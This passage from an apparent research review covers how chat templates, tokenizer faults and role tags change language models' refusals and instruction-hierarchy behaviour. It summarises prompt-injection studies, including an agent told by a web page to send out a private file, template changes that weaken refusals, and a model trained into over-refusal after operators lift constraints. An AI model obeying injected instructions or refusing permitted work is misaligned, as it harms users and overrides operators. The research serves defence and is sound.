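A tokenizer turns text into token IDs, the numbers a model takes as input. Some tokenizers add a beginning-of-sequence token to any text they receive, even if the template has already supplied one. In *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer*, irvingjr traced one duplicate to code that filled in the template first and tokenized the result separately. Hugging Face warns that extra control tokens often hurt performance. It recommends doing both steps at once, or turning off the automatic tokens in the second step.

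Whitespace errors are harder to see. In an example from hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas*, the training software encodes a word, a line break and a turn-start token as 6504, 13 and 32001, but the server that later runs the model drops the line break and produces only 6504 and 32001. An added space can also matter. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) explains that tokenizers usually merge a space with the word next to it, so a lone space at the end of the prompt becomes an unusual token of its own. This token also falls in the template region, which refusal depends on heavily in many models.

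Some differences between training and use are deliberate. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a newer version of the open Swiss model, describes a training template that inserts an empty system block when a conversation has no system message, so that no user text can take that position. The released template instead inserts a short default prompt that names the model and the kinds of input it accepts. A researcher who uses the released template without a system message therefore does not reproduce the training condition. Either version is reasonable for a test, but researchers should report which one they used.

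A test can also omit the template. The documentation of lm-evaluation-harness, a program for running benchmarks, describes the template as an option that the researcher switches on. A published refusal rate is hard to interpret unless readers know whether the template was used.

### Control tokens that return as ordinary text

Conversations with several turns are more error-prone because software often stores the history as text and tokenizes it again before each new reply. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) explains that this usually, but not always, reproduces the original tokens. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own replies, a mismatch means the model is trained on a sequence it never produced. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) describes the remedy, token-in-token-out, which requires the trainer to evaluate exactly the tokens that the model read and wrote.

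Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, found a serious case of this problem while testing gpt-oss-120b as a coding agent. The model writes in a format called Harmony, which has separate channels for reasoning, tool calls and the final answer. Reserved control tokens mark where each channel and message begins. The failure had four steps:

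1. At temperature 1.0, the model occasionally produced a control token in the wrong place.
2. The server converted the reply into named fields, and the misplaced token became part of a field, for example the name of a tool.
3. The agent software stored those fields as the conversation history.
4. On the next turn, the server rebuilt the prompt from the stored fields and encoded the stray marker as several ordinary text tokens instead of one reserved token.

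Once the marker was in the history, the server could not distinguish it from text with the same spelling. In one run, the model tried to read part of a file, but the marker was attached to the name of the file-reading tool, so the agent software rejected the name as invalid. The model's reasoning treated the error as its own mistake, and after a failed retry, the model ran a search instead.

Gupta and colleagues noticed the problem through the server's cache. Each request in a long conversation repeats nearly everything from the previous one, so the server should be able to reuse most of its earlier work. In their case, the reused share sometimes dropped to zero in the middle of a run, which meant the new prompt no longer matched the stored one.

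After the repair, the server reported a malformed reply as an error, so the agent software could request a new one before anything entered the history. The model's score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, rose from 42% to 64.64%, slightly above the 62% that OpenAI had published. This gain reflects the effect of all the malformed tool calls, not only the faulty re-encoding. The study did not measure refusals either. It does show that a fault in the template can look like a weakness of the model, and a researcher who saw only the 42% score would have had no reason to suspect the server.

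### Comparing token IDs with a reference

The check for all these faults is to render the same conversation with the developer's own template and tokenizer and with the system under test, then compare the token IDs. Comparing the text is not enough, because a control token looks identical on the screen to a string of ordinary tokens that spells it out, and some software omits control tokens when it converts IDs back into text.

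The researcher should take the IDs from the last point before they enter the model, since a server may change the prompt after the researcher's code has run. The researcher then finds the first position where the two sequences differ and decodes a few tokens on either side. The table lists the typical patterns.

| Difference from the reference | Likely fault |
| --- | --- |
| The first ID appears twice | The template and the tokenizer both added a beginning-of-sequence token |
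| One ID is missing next to a control token | A line break has disappeared |
| There is one extra ID at the very end | A stray space follows the assistant header |
| The sequence stops after the user's turn | The assistant header is missing |
| Extra IDs follow the system header | The template inserted a default system prompt or a date |
| Several ordinary IDs replace one reserved ID | Software rebuilt the history from text |

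A single test conversation will not reveal all of these, so the test set should include conversations with and without a system message, with several turns and, if the product uses tools, with a tool call. Templates that insert the current date, as Meta's example for Llama 3.1 does, need a fixed date for the comparison, because otherwise the token IDs change daily. The comparison should cover every token ID, not only those of tokens registered as special. In Apertus 1.5, for instance, the two markers around the model's reasoning are ordinary vocabulary items so that other software can find them in the decoded text.

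A second check, for longer conversations, is to render the first two turns and then the first three. The shorter sequence should usually appear unchanged at the start of the longer one. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* lists a function that tests for this property, which it calls prefix-preserving. Some differences are intentional, as when the software for gpt-oss drops the model's earlier reasoning from the history, but the researcher should be able to explain every one.

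A mismatch in token IDs proves only that the inputs differ. To find out whether the difference affects refusals, the researcher has to send the same borderline requests in both formats, with the usual repeats and control run.

### What happens when parts of the template are missing

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on three small open models. They removed parts of the template and measured how often the models produced harmful content on HarmBench, using 1,600 requests (five versions of each of 320 harmful behaviours). A classifier judged the replies.

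| Input format | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full chat template | 12.2% | 11.6% | 17.7% |
| No tokens marking the start of the sequence or the end of a turn | 16.4% | 15.7% | 32.4% |
| No role tags | 22.3% | 17.8% | 48.8% |
| Plain-text headings instead of the template | 35.4% | 17.8% | 33.9% |
| The request alone | 35.7% | 14.5% | 32.1% |

Removing the whole chat template nearly tripled Llama's harmful-compliance rate on the same requests but hardly changed Gemma's. Qwen's rate was highest when only the role tags were removed, rather than the whole template. The Gemma and Qwen results don't fit the idea that each part of the template adds some caution. No single token explains the results in all three models, so a developer can't protect an unfamiliar model by checking only one token thought to be critical.

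Some of the smaller differences may be chance. Gemma's rise from 11.6% to 14.5% is 47 extra harmful replies in 1,600, and the five versions of each behaviour are not independent of one another. Besides control tokens, Qwen's template adds a default system message, which is missing when the model receives only the request. Gemma's template adds none, which may partly explain why Gemma changed so little.

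The rates do not measure how often the models refused. Without an assistant header, for example, a rambling continuation of the user's text would count as safe. Budathoki and colleagues also used only harmful requests in this test, so the results cannot show whether the missing tokens changed d' or c. Running XSTest's safe prompts in the same five formats would help answer that.

The results fit older evidence from Jiang, Xu and colleagues (*ChatBug*, 2024) and from Lin and colleagues. Most of the models they tested became more likely to answer harmful requests when the prompt departed from the template. Some departures were as small as a stray space, though Llama 2 and Llama 3 hardly reacted to the space.

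Training a model on altered templates can make it more robust but worse at general conversation. When Jiang and colleagues did this with Vicuna, an early open chat model, it stopped nearly all the failures, but the model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general conversation, fell from 6.28 to 6.02. The drop may not be specific to this kind of training, because just adding a safety system prompt lowered the score to 6.07. The test examples also had the same kinds of alteration as the training examples, so the results don't show whether the model would handle other kinds.

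For small open models, *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, is now too cautious in calling the influence of format on safety scores "a testable concern rather than a demonstrated effect". Ulurmak and Kurban reason from tests of ability, such as a finding that changes of format moved Llama 2 13B's accuracy by as much as 76 points. But the 2024 studies had already measured harmful compliance directly, and Budathoki and colleagues published their ablations in September 2026, after the survey's main search ended in June.

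The survey's caution is more reasonable for the leading commercial models, because their providers usually apply the template on their own servers, where outside researchers cannot remove a token to test its effect. Ulurmak and Kurban's advice is sound in either case. They recommend publishing the exact template and trying reasonable variations before treating a safety score as independent of format. In the table above, Llama is safer than Qwen with the full template but slightly less safe with the request alone, so even a ranking of models may depend on the format.

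### Fine-tuning without the safety prompt

Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model on examples from their own field, and this can weaken its refusals even when every example is harmless. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* that using the same template in training and in use, though the obvious approach, can be the worst choice for safety.

They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with and without Meta's recommended safety prompt, a system message telling the model to be helpful, honest and safe. They then tested each version on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as harmful compliance.

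| Safety prompt in fine-tuning | Safety prompt in use | Harmful compliance | Mathematics accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not fine-tuned | No | 2.75% | 20.3% |
| Not fine-tuned | Yes | 0.00% | 6.5% |
| No | No | 11.00% | 33.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.08% | 33.5% |
| Yes | No | 6.83% | 31.6% |
| No | Yes | 1.08% | 30.0% |

Leaving the prompt out of fine-tuning and adding it afterwards was the safest combination, with a harmful-compliance rate of 1.08%, but accuracy was 3.5 points lower than when the prompt was used throughout. Using the prompt throughout led to a higher harmful-compliance rate than never using it.

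A likely explanation is that in the fine-tuning data, the safety prompt always comes before a question the model should answer. After thousands of such examples, the model may stop associating the prompt with refusing. Lyu and colleagues say they do not understand the mechanism well, but they found that a model fine-tuned with one safety prompt was still less safe when tested with a different one. The damage is therefore not limited to the exact wording used in training.

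The advice also worked for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its harmful-compliance rate was 27.0% with the safety prompt in both training and use, and 4.5% with the prompt only in use. Accuracy hardly changed (73.1% and 72.4%). The results for Mistral 7B were similar. With OpenOrca, a more general dataset, Llama 2's harmful-compliance rates were 21.5% and 2.5%.

The more familiar remedy is to add examples of refusals to the training data. Lyu and colleagues mixed in 2,483 harmful requests with safe replies, which lowered harmful compliance on DirectHarm4 to 2.5% even when the safety prompt was used in both fine-tuning and testing. But these examples closely resembled the test requests. The same model complied with 12% of 100 requests that began like a mathematics problem and ended with something harmful. A model fine-tuned without the safety prompt but tested with it complied with 5% of these requests, or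 4% when refusal examples were added to its training data. Changing the prompt between fine-tuning and use therefore protected against a kind of request that the safety data had not covered.

The experiments do not test for false refusals. Models have little reason to refuse mathematics problems, so accuracy on them would not show whether a model had become too cautious. Llama 2 70B refused many of XSTest's safe prompts when it used the same safety prompt, so restoring that prompt after fine-tuning may also restore some of the excess caution. A developer who follows the advice should compare all four combinations on safe borderline requests as well as harmful ones.

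### Distillation with and without the chat template

Budathoki and colleagues asked a similar question about distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". They distilled the three small models from larger members of the same families, on a dataset of 11,435 harmless instructions and answers. The training minimised a combination of two losses:

loss = 0.5 × (loss on the reference answer) + 0.5 × (distance from the teacher's token probabilities)

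One version of each student was trained with the family's normal chat template, and the other on plain text with the headings "Instruction" and "Response" and no control tokens. Both were then tested for safety with the normal template. The table gives harmful-compliance rates on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another set of unsafe requests. It also gives ROUGE-L scores, which measure how closely a student's answers to ordinary instructions match the wording of reference answers.

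| Student | Distillation format | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before distillation | 26.7% | 12.2% | 19.8 |
| | Plain text | 27.4% | 29.8% | 24.8 |
| | Chat template | 30.9% | 39.8% | 29.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Before distillation | 16.0% | 11.6% | 22.4 |
| | Plain text | 19.2% | 14.3% | 23.6 |
| | Chat template | 51.4% | 19.6% | 30.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Before distillation | 36.3% | 17.7% | 22.5 |
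| | Plain text | 34.9% | 17.8% | 24.0 |
| | Chat template | 41.0% | 30.8% | 29.0 |

Distillation with the chat template left every student less safe than distillation with plain text. Gemma's compliance rate on SORRY-Bench, a test of harmful requests, rose from 16.0% to 51.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning without a teacher caused similar damage, including in the larger 9-billion-parameter Gemma, whose rate rose from 12.1% to 46.4% with the chat template but only to 12.6% with plain text.

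Budathoki and colleagues suggest distilling with plain text and then using the chat template as normal. But the plain-text students also learned much less. Their ROUGE-L gains were 53% of the chat-template students' gains for Llama, 23% for Qwen and 16% for Gemma. Perhaps they stayed safe because the training failed to affect their behaviour in the chat format.

Results with plain-text prompts support this suspicion. The plain-text students complied with more SORRY-Bench requests than the original models did: 50.6% against 35.2% for Llama, 41.0% against 19.9% for Gemma and 57.7% against 44.9% for Qwen. These students had become less safe, but mostly outside the format of the main test. On HarmBench with plain-text prompts, Gemma's plain-text student was less safe than its chat-template student, at 34.8% against 27.6%. A developer who follows the suggestion therefore has to make sure users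 can't reach the model without its chat template.

Lyu and colleagues' approach seems to be the better tradeoff, because it changes only the system message and keeps the control tokens. They also tried fine-tuning Llama 2 with no control tokens and then using the full template with its safety prompt. Harmful compliance was only 0.42%, but accuracy was 23.8%, compared with 30.0% when they left only the safety prompt out of fine-tuning.

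Mixing the two formats may also keep most of the benefit. When half of Gemma's training examples used the chat template, ROUGE-L reached 29.6, close to the 30.2 of full chat training, while SORRY-Bench compliance rose to 38.9% instead of 51.4%. Llama got about 90% of the extra improvement in ROUGE-L with about a quarter of the extra harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench. Budathoki and colleagues call the protection limited, and Gemma's 38.9% is still far too high, so a developer would need other safety training as well.

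### Whether the teacher's or the student's format matters

In distillation, the teacher and the student can receive the same example in different formats. Budathoki and colleagues tried all four combinations of teacher and student format with Llama and Gemma.

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
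| Plain text | Plain text | 27.4% | 29.8% | 19.2% | 14.3% |
| Plain text | Chat | 26.4% | 11.4% | 16.9% | 12.5% |
| Chat | Plain text | 28.3% | 13.4% | 18.3% | 12.8% |
| Chat | Chat | 30.9% | 39.8% | 51.4% | 19.6% |

Giving only the student the chat template raised the rates by between 1.2 and 2.3 points over the original models, too little to distinguish from chance with any confidence. The large increases appeared when both used it. These results do not support their conclusion that the student's format is the main cause of the damage.

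It is also odd that a chat-format student with a plain-text teacher did so well, because half of its loss came from the reference answers in chat format, and training on those answers alone had raised Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate to 53.2%. The mismatched teacher may have held back the student's learning in general. Budathoki and colleagues do not report ROUGE-L for the mismatched pairs, so it is unclear whether those students improved at anything.

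Several figures in the paper are also inconsistent:

- Llama's HarmBench rate after plain-text distillation is 29.8% in the main results, but about 12.5% with two other versions of the distillation loss. The higher figure may be an error or an unlucky run.
- The paper states that mixing formats never lowers harmful compliance below the plain-text level. Yet Llama's half-and-half mixture has a HarmBench rate of 23.1%, which is below 29.8%.
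- For ordinary fine-tuning of Llama and Gemma, some entries in a table of percentages are evidently fractions. One gives Llama's harmful-compliance rate on a set of 520 requests as 0.0096%, which is less than one reply. It is probably 0.96%, or five replies.
- Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate after plain-text fine-tuning is 28.71% in two tables and 17.80% in a third. The first number is identical to a Llama result, so it may be a copying mistake.

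The main comparison between chat and plain text holds despite these problems, because Qwen and the other distillation losses show the same result. But the problems undermine the paper's argument that learning less is not the only reason the plain-text students are safer. Budathoki and colleagues support this argument with a plain-text Llama student that had a lower ROUGE-L score than a chat-tuned one but a higher HarmBench rate, and that rate is the doubtful 29.8%.

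### The shift in the refusal direction

Budathoki and colleagues also used SORRY-Bench requests and harmless instructions to compute a refusal direction for each model before and after distillation. After plain-text distillation, the new direction was almost the same as the old one, with a cosine of 0.97 to 0.99. After distillation with the chat template, the cosine was 0.75 for Llama, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.53 for Gemma. The distance between the average hidden states for the two sets of prompts shrank by 9%, 30% and 52% respectively.

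They take this as evidence that the chat template caused a deeper change than a new style of reply. However, the harmless instructions came from the dataset on which the students had just trained. Learning to answer those instructions in chat format would probably change the students' hidden states in that format, and so rotate the direction, even if their refusals did not weaken. Harmless prompts from another source would make a better test. A shorter distance between the averages does not prove that the model separates the groups less well, because separation also depends on how widely the hidden states vary within each group.

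A small experiment on 40 harmful requests shows that the direction still affected behaviour. Removing it from the chat-template students raised harmful compliance from 25% to 62.5% for Gemma and from 20% to 55% for Qwen. Llama's rate fell from 35% to 20%, but nine of its 40 replies had become repetitive or irrelevant, so the drop was not an improvement in safety. Adding the original model's direction to the plain-text students lowered harmful compliance in all three families. Nobody added the original direction back to the chat-template students, which would have been the most direct test of whether its rotation caused their loss of safety.

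## Testing which role the model takes a text to come from

Removing the role tags made three small models produce more harmful content, but a prompt without tags also differs from everything in their chat training. A better-controlled test keeps the template valid and moves the same text from one role to another. Any change in refusals is then due to the role. If refusals stay the same, the model may be using something other than the tags to determine where the text comes from.

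### The intended ranking of roles

Suppose the operator of a chat product writes "Do not give terminal commands" in the system message, and a user asks for the exact command that kills a Python process. The model cannot satisfy both. The instruction hierarchy is the rule for such conflicts: the instruction from the higher-ranked source wins, so the model should withhold the command. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) credits Wallace and colleagues (2024) with formalising the idea. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, give the order as

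system > user > conversation history > tool output

and define what the model should follow as

active instructions = all instructions − those that conflict with one from a higher-ranked source

Whether a text counts as an instruction depends on the rest of the conversation. In an example from Kariyappa and Suh, a tool returns an email whose sender asks when a company will release its next model. If the user wanted a summary of new emails, the question is only material for the summary. If the user told the model to answer new emails, the question becomes a request to share project details, which the system message forbids.

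Models that do well with two ranks of sources can fail with more. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored above 99% on conventional two-level tests but only 39.5% on conflicts among many ranked sources, where the best of ten models reached 42.7%. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that stating the ranking in the prompt helps little.

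### Changing one thing at a time

A failure on such a test does not show what went wrong, because an operator's line normally differs from a user's in three ways. It comes earlier, it has a different role tag, and its wording often identifies it as a policy. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separate the three by keeping each instruction's text fixed. In the example above, the operator's line would appear under the heading "Operator policy for this deployment" in four versions:

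- in the system message, before the user's conflicting line
- in a user message, before the user's conflicting line
- in the system message, after the user's conflicting line
- in a user message, after the user's conflicting line

Comparing the first two versions shows the effect of the role when the line comes first, and comparing the last two shows it when the line comes last.

Each instruction also needs a run without a conflicting instruction, since a model may fail to follow it for unrelated reasons. In such runs, Laddha and colleagues found that models followed a line from the user up to 25 percentage points more often than the same line returned by a tool. The researcher should also confirm that the template can express every version. For example, Qwen 3.5's template rejects a system message that does not come first, and Gemma 3 has no tool role.

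### Role probes

Behavioural tests show which instruction the model followed, but not whether it registered the roles. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) used a probe to look for roles in the model's hidden states. They trained it on 250 passages of ordinary web text, wrapping each passage in turn in the tags for system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The same words appeared under all five roles, so only the tags could distinguish them. A probe trained on ordinary conversations could have learned style instead, because user messages differ from replies in style as well as in tags.

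The probe reads the hidden state h of each token inside the tags and gives a probability for every role:

P(role k | h) = exp(wₖ · h + bₖ) / Σ exp(wⱼ · h + bⱼ) over all roles j

Ye and colleagues also had to control for distance from the start of the text, because in many reasoning models the reply comes after a block of reasoning. They put random filler in that block and matching filler before the other roles, so that the probe could not use distance to tell the roles apart.

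They then applied the probe to a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models, about growing tomatoes. They tested the conversation with correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside one user message. The table gives the average probability the probe assigned to the role each text was written in.

| Style of the text | Correct tags | No tags | All tagged as user |
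| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant's reply | 96% | 92% | 92% |

Text that reads like the model's reasoning scored as reasoning regardless of its tags, which Ye and colleagues call role confusion. A larger test supported the case study's finding: in 200 conversations with each of four models, user messages still scored between 76% and 88% as user text after the researchers retagged them as tool output.

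Ye and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space" (the model's hidden states). The probe could learn to tell the roles apart on neutral text only because tags leave a trace in those states. Retagging the conversations also lowered the average user score in gpt-oss-20b from 99.7% to 87.6%, a drop of almost 4 in log-odds (a rough figure, since the scores are averages over many tokens). And because the five probabilities must add up to 100%, the probe cannot show that a text both sounds like reasoning and carries a user tag. A model could store the true tag in another direction that this probe does not measure.

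### Role confusion and agent failures

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict behaviour. Text that imitated a model's own reasoning often led models to answer harmful requests, and rewriting the same argument in ordinary prose cut its success rate from 61% to 10%.

In a second experiment, gpt-oss-20b worked as an agent, a model that carries out a task by calling tools. It had to summarise web pages containing an instruction to send a private file elsewhere. It should have treated this instruction as data. Only the text around the instruction varied. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group where the instruction scored lowest as user text and 70% of the time in the group where it scored highest.

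Part of this could reflect what the surrounding text said about its source, so Ye and colleagues fitted a regression that controlled for it. The coefficient on the user score was 6.01, with a standard error of 1.30. A score 10 percentage points higher was thus associated with multiplying the odds of obeying by e^0.601, or about 1.8. This does not establish that the score causes the failure, because the surrounding text might affect both. But a developer with access to the hidden states can use the score as a warning before the agent acts.

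For the system role, unlike the others, position mattered more than style. When Ye and colleagues moved gpt-oss-20b's system message to the 100th token of a conversation, it scored about 5% as system text, even with its proper tags. Untagged text at the start scored close to 100%. In 160 conflicts between a system message and a user message, the ratio of system score to user score helped predict which one the model would follow, with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens.

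### Position, role and label in 14 open models

Laddha and colleagues studied the same question through models' behaviour, on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, WhoWins, has 1,080 everyday software scenarios with conflicting instructions, such as five ways to write the field names in a file. Code checks which instruction the reply followed, so the results do not depend on a judge model. They tested 14 open models, most with reasoning both off and on, for a total of 26 settings and almost 1.9 million replies.

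When two conflicting instructions shared one message, the first took precedence between 72% and 95% of the time. When they were in separate messages, that fell to between 23% and 63%. Putting the same instructions in one message or two can therefore change which one takes precedence in a test, even if the wording is identical.

The table gives ranges over the settings in each model family. The rates count only replies that followed one of the competing instructions. The role effects come from comparing the operator's line in the real system message (the developer message in gpt-oss) with the same labelled text in a user message.

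| Result | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Later of two separate messages wins (user, tool and memory lines) | 69% to 89% | 60% to 81% | 51% to 58% |
| Operator's line wins when sent first in its real role | 6% to 17% | 12% to 42% | 63% to 76% |
| Role effect, sent first: choosing a tool or a file location | −49 to −6 points | −30 to −9 points | −14 to −11 points |
| Role effect, sent first: output format | −4 to +3 points | no clear drop | +11 to +14 points |
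| Role effect, sent first: order of steps, or refusal | clear drop in 8 of 10 settings | clear drop in 12 of 14 settings | +19 to +26 points |
| Role effect, sent last: all tasks | −17 to +3 points | not possible | +25 to +33 points |

In the Qwen models, the system role gave an operator's line little or no protection and often weakened it. In gpt-oss, the developer role clearly helped in most tasks. When the line came last, the developer message won about 88% of the time, while the same labelled text without that role won 54% to 63%, a difference of 1.4 to 1.8 in log-odds. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank developer messages above user messages, which may explain the contrast, but the two families also differ in chat format, and the gpt-oss family has only two models. The smaller one often took no action. Counting those replies as losses lowers the operator's win rate in that model from 63%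 to 35%, about the same as in the best Qwen 3.5 model.

The system role may have done badly in the tool and file tasks because of how the templates work. All three templates put the list of available tools in the system or developer turn, so changing the role also moved the operator's line relative to that list. The format tasks offered no task tools, and performance did not drop on them in any setting. But the list cannot fully explain the drop, because the ordering and refusal tasks also offered tools, and the developer role helped with those in gpt-oss.

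The refusal scenarios are the most relevant to this report, though they do not measure safety training. In one, a scratch directory is full, and one instruction is to clear it while the other is to decline and report. The correct outcome depends only on who gave which instruction. The set has only 120 of these scenarios, and the published results combine them with 240 about the order of steps. An operator who wants a model to decline certain requests should therefore test that policy separately, in the system message and in a labelled user message.

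### Moving a wrong claim out of the model's own reasoning

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect of role tags in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They studied whether a model points out an error, such as 5 × 16 = 96. They planted the wrong claim in the model's own reasoning and asked it to audit that reasoning. In other versions, they added a copy of the claim as a user message, a tool result or a memory entry in a system message. A checksum confirmed that the claim was identical every time.

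Models explicitly rejected more errors when the claim was moved to an outside role. The share they rejected rose by 23 to 93 percentage points in ten of twelve combinations of model and task, and by smaller amounts that could be chance in the other two. On logic puzzles, Llama 3.3 70B never rejected the claim when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, but rejected it 93% of the time when it came from a user.

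Since these versions contained a second copy of the claim, the copy itself might have drawn attention to the error. Chen and colleagues checked this by repeating the claim inside the model's reasoning, which raised the rate by only 6.7 points. They also added the elements of the memory entry step by step for Qwen 2.5 72B on arithmetic:

| Presentation of the second copy | Errors explicitly rejected |
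| --- | --- |
| No second copy | 16.7% |
| In square brackets | 33.3% |
| After the word "NOTE" | 36.7% |
| In a meaningless tag, with no role | 40.0% |
| In a memory tag, in a system message | 70.0% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the last 30 points to the role tag. However, the final step adds both the system role and the word "memory", and a nonsense word in the same role did worse than "memory", so the role alone accounts for less than 30 points. Each combination had only 30 tasks, so 30 points is nine tasks.

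The experiment measured whether the models mentioned the error, but they often reached the right final answer without doing so. Relabelling barely changed the accuracy of final answers. The experiment also used tasks on which the model had already failed to correct itself, so the increases would be smaller on a typical set. None of the tests involved refusals. But developers sometimes ask a model to check its own draft for unsafe content, and these results are a reason to test whether it objects more often when the draft is presented as someone else's message.

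The wording of the instructions could also override the effect of the role. Qwen 2.5 72B adopted a false claim from a memory entry 3.3% of the time by default, but 70% after a one-sentence instruction to treat the memory as true and not verify it.

### Shortcuts learned in place of roles

Training a model on the ranking does not guarantee that it learns to use the tags. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Illusion of Role Separation* with a test of refusals. The system message told the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice, and the user then made one. The researchers also added a line telling the model to ignore the constraints, either in the user's message or in the system message. The model should follow this line only in the system message, where it comes from the operator, who is entitled to lift the constraints.

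| Model | Refusals, line in user message | Refusals, line in system message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 after training on the hierarchy | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The trained model refused nearly every time in the system column as well as the user column, so it had almost stopped distinguishing the roles. The user column alone would not reveal this, because both models did very well there. If refusals in the user column count as hits and those in the system column as false alarms, the signal-detection measure d' fell from about 2.4 to 0.4, assuming 500 replies per cell (50 prompts sampled ten times each). The training seems to have made the model more likely to refuse after a suspicious phrase, whoever wrote it. Some refusals in the system column are defensible, because a system message that sets a constraint and then lifts it contradicts itself, but that applies equally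 to both models.

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to treat system text as the task and user text only as material for it. The model learned two shortcuts:

- **Type of task:** the training data put jobs such as grammar checking in the system message. When the researchers swapped the contents of the two messages, the model's output hardly changed. Adding swapped examples to the training data largely corrected this. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) builds such swapped pairs into its training set.
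- **Distance from the start:** the model favoured whatever came first. A few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", placed before the main instruction cut its accuracy on one test from 100% to below 50%. The same sentences did much less damage after the instruction.

To confirm that distance was responsible, the researchers moved the main instruction away from the start without adding meaningful text. Accuracy fell both when they inserted blank tokens and, in a separate test, when they changed only the position numbers, which mark where each token is in the sequence.

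Their remedy, position-enhanced fine-tuning, uses the same numbers. It leaves a gap of d between the two roles during training and use:

position of a system token = its normal position

position of a user token = its normal position + d

If the system message ends at position 8 and d is 512, the user's message starts at position 521 instead of 9. The order within each message stays the same. Every user token's position now indicates its role. The software assigns the positions, so a user cannot fake them the way they could imitate a style of writing.

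The table shows what share of attempts to override the system message each model resisted after training on the original data, without swapped examples. The test sets come from online games in which players try to get past a model's instructions.

| Test set | Llama, ordinary training | Llama, with gap | Gemma, ordinary training | Gemma, with gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gandalf Summarization | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
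| Gandalf Ignore | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| TensorTrust Extraction | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| TensorTrust Hijacking | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap helped most on the extraction set and made Llama slightly worse on one of the other sets. It also reduced the damage from sentences placed before the main instruction. On ordinary inputs to the same task, Llama's accuracy was 96% with a gap of 512, slightly below the 98% it reached after ordinary training.

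The larger drawback for a chat assistant is that this training teaches the model never to take instructions from the user. In one training example, the model has to classify a question as fact, opinion or hypothetical, so it should answer "What if humans could live forever?" with "Hypothetical" and not discuss the idea. An assistant trained only this way might classify the Python question instead of answering it. The gap could still be useful in training that lets users give instructions, but Wang and colleagues did not test that.

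### Where tags matter and where they don't

In these studies, models often relied on other clues more than on the role tag. In Ye and colleagues' probes, a distinctive style outweighed the tag. Wang and colleagues' models relied on the type of task and the distance from the start, and in WhoWins the order of the messages mattered more than the system role for most Qwen models. The direction of the position effect varied, though. Wang and colleagues' Llama favoured the text nearest the start, while Qwen 3 usually followed the later of two messages.

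Tags clearly matter in gpt-oss's handling of developer messages and in Chen and colleagues' relabelled errors. Both experiments used short, plain texts. Anyone could have written a line such as "5 × 16 = 96", so the tag is one of the few clues to its source. Ye and colleagues' conversations, by contrast, were full of phrases typical of a user or of a model's reasoning. A plausible explanation is that the tag determines which role the model takes a text to come from when the text itself does not show who wrote it. A direct test would write the same content in a plain and a distinctive style, present each version under two different role tags, and check whether changing the tag has less effect on the distinctive version.

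Low scores on a role probe also don't prove that a tag has no effect on behaviour. The probe's score for gpt-oss-20b's system message was very low when the message came late, yet in WhoWins both gpt-oss models obeyed late developer messages far more often than the same text from a user. This comparison is only suggestive because system and developer messages are different roles, and gpt-oss keeps its system message for settings such as its identity and the date. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) went beyond probing by inserting the internal coordinates of another role into a user message, which changed the role that models reported for it.

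A model can also recognize the roles correctly and still break the ranking. Kariyappa and Suh told Gemma 4 31B in the system message to answer only in English and later had the user ask for French. With one exchange between the two instructions, the model kept to English 61.7% of the time, but with eight, it never did. Yet when asked directly, it detected both the conflict and the faulty reply almost perfectly.

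They also read the written reasoning behind failures on safety tasks. In most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures, the reasoning reached the right decision but the reply violated it. In most of Qwen3.6-35B's, the reasoning found the relevant instructions but resolved the conflict between them wrongly. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model computes, but these cases suggest that misread roles don't explain every failure. A developer whose model ignores its system message should first ask it which instructions conflict, since better role marking will not help if it can already identify them.

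### Refusal and the assistant character

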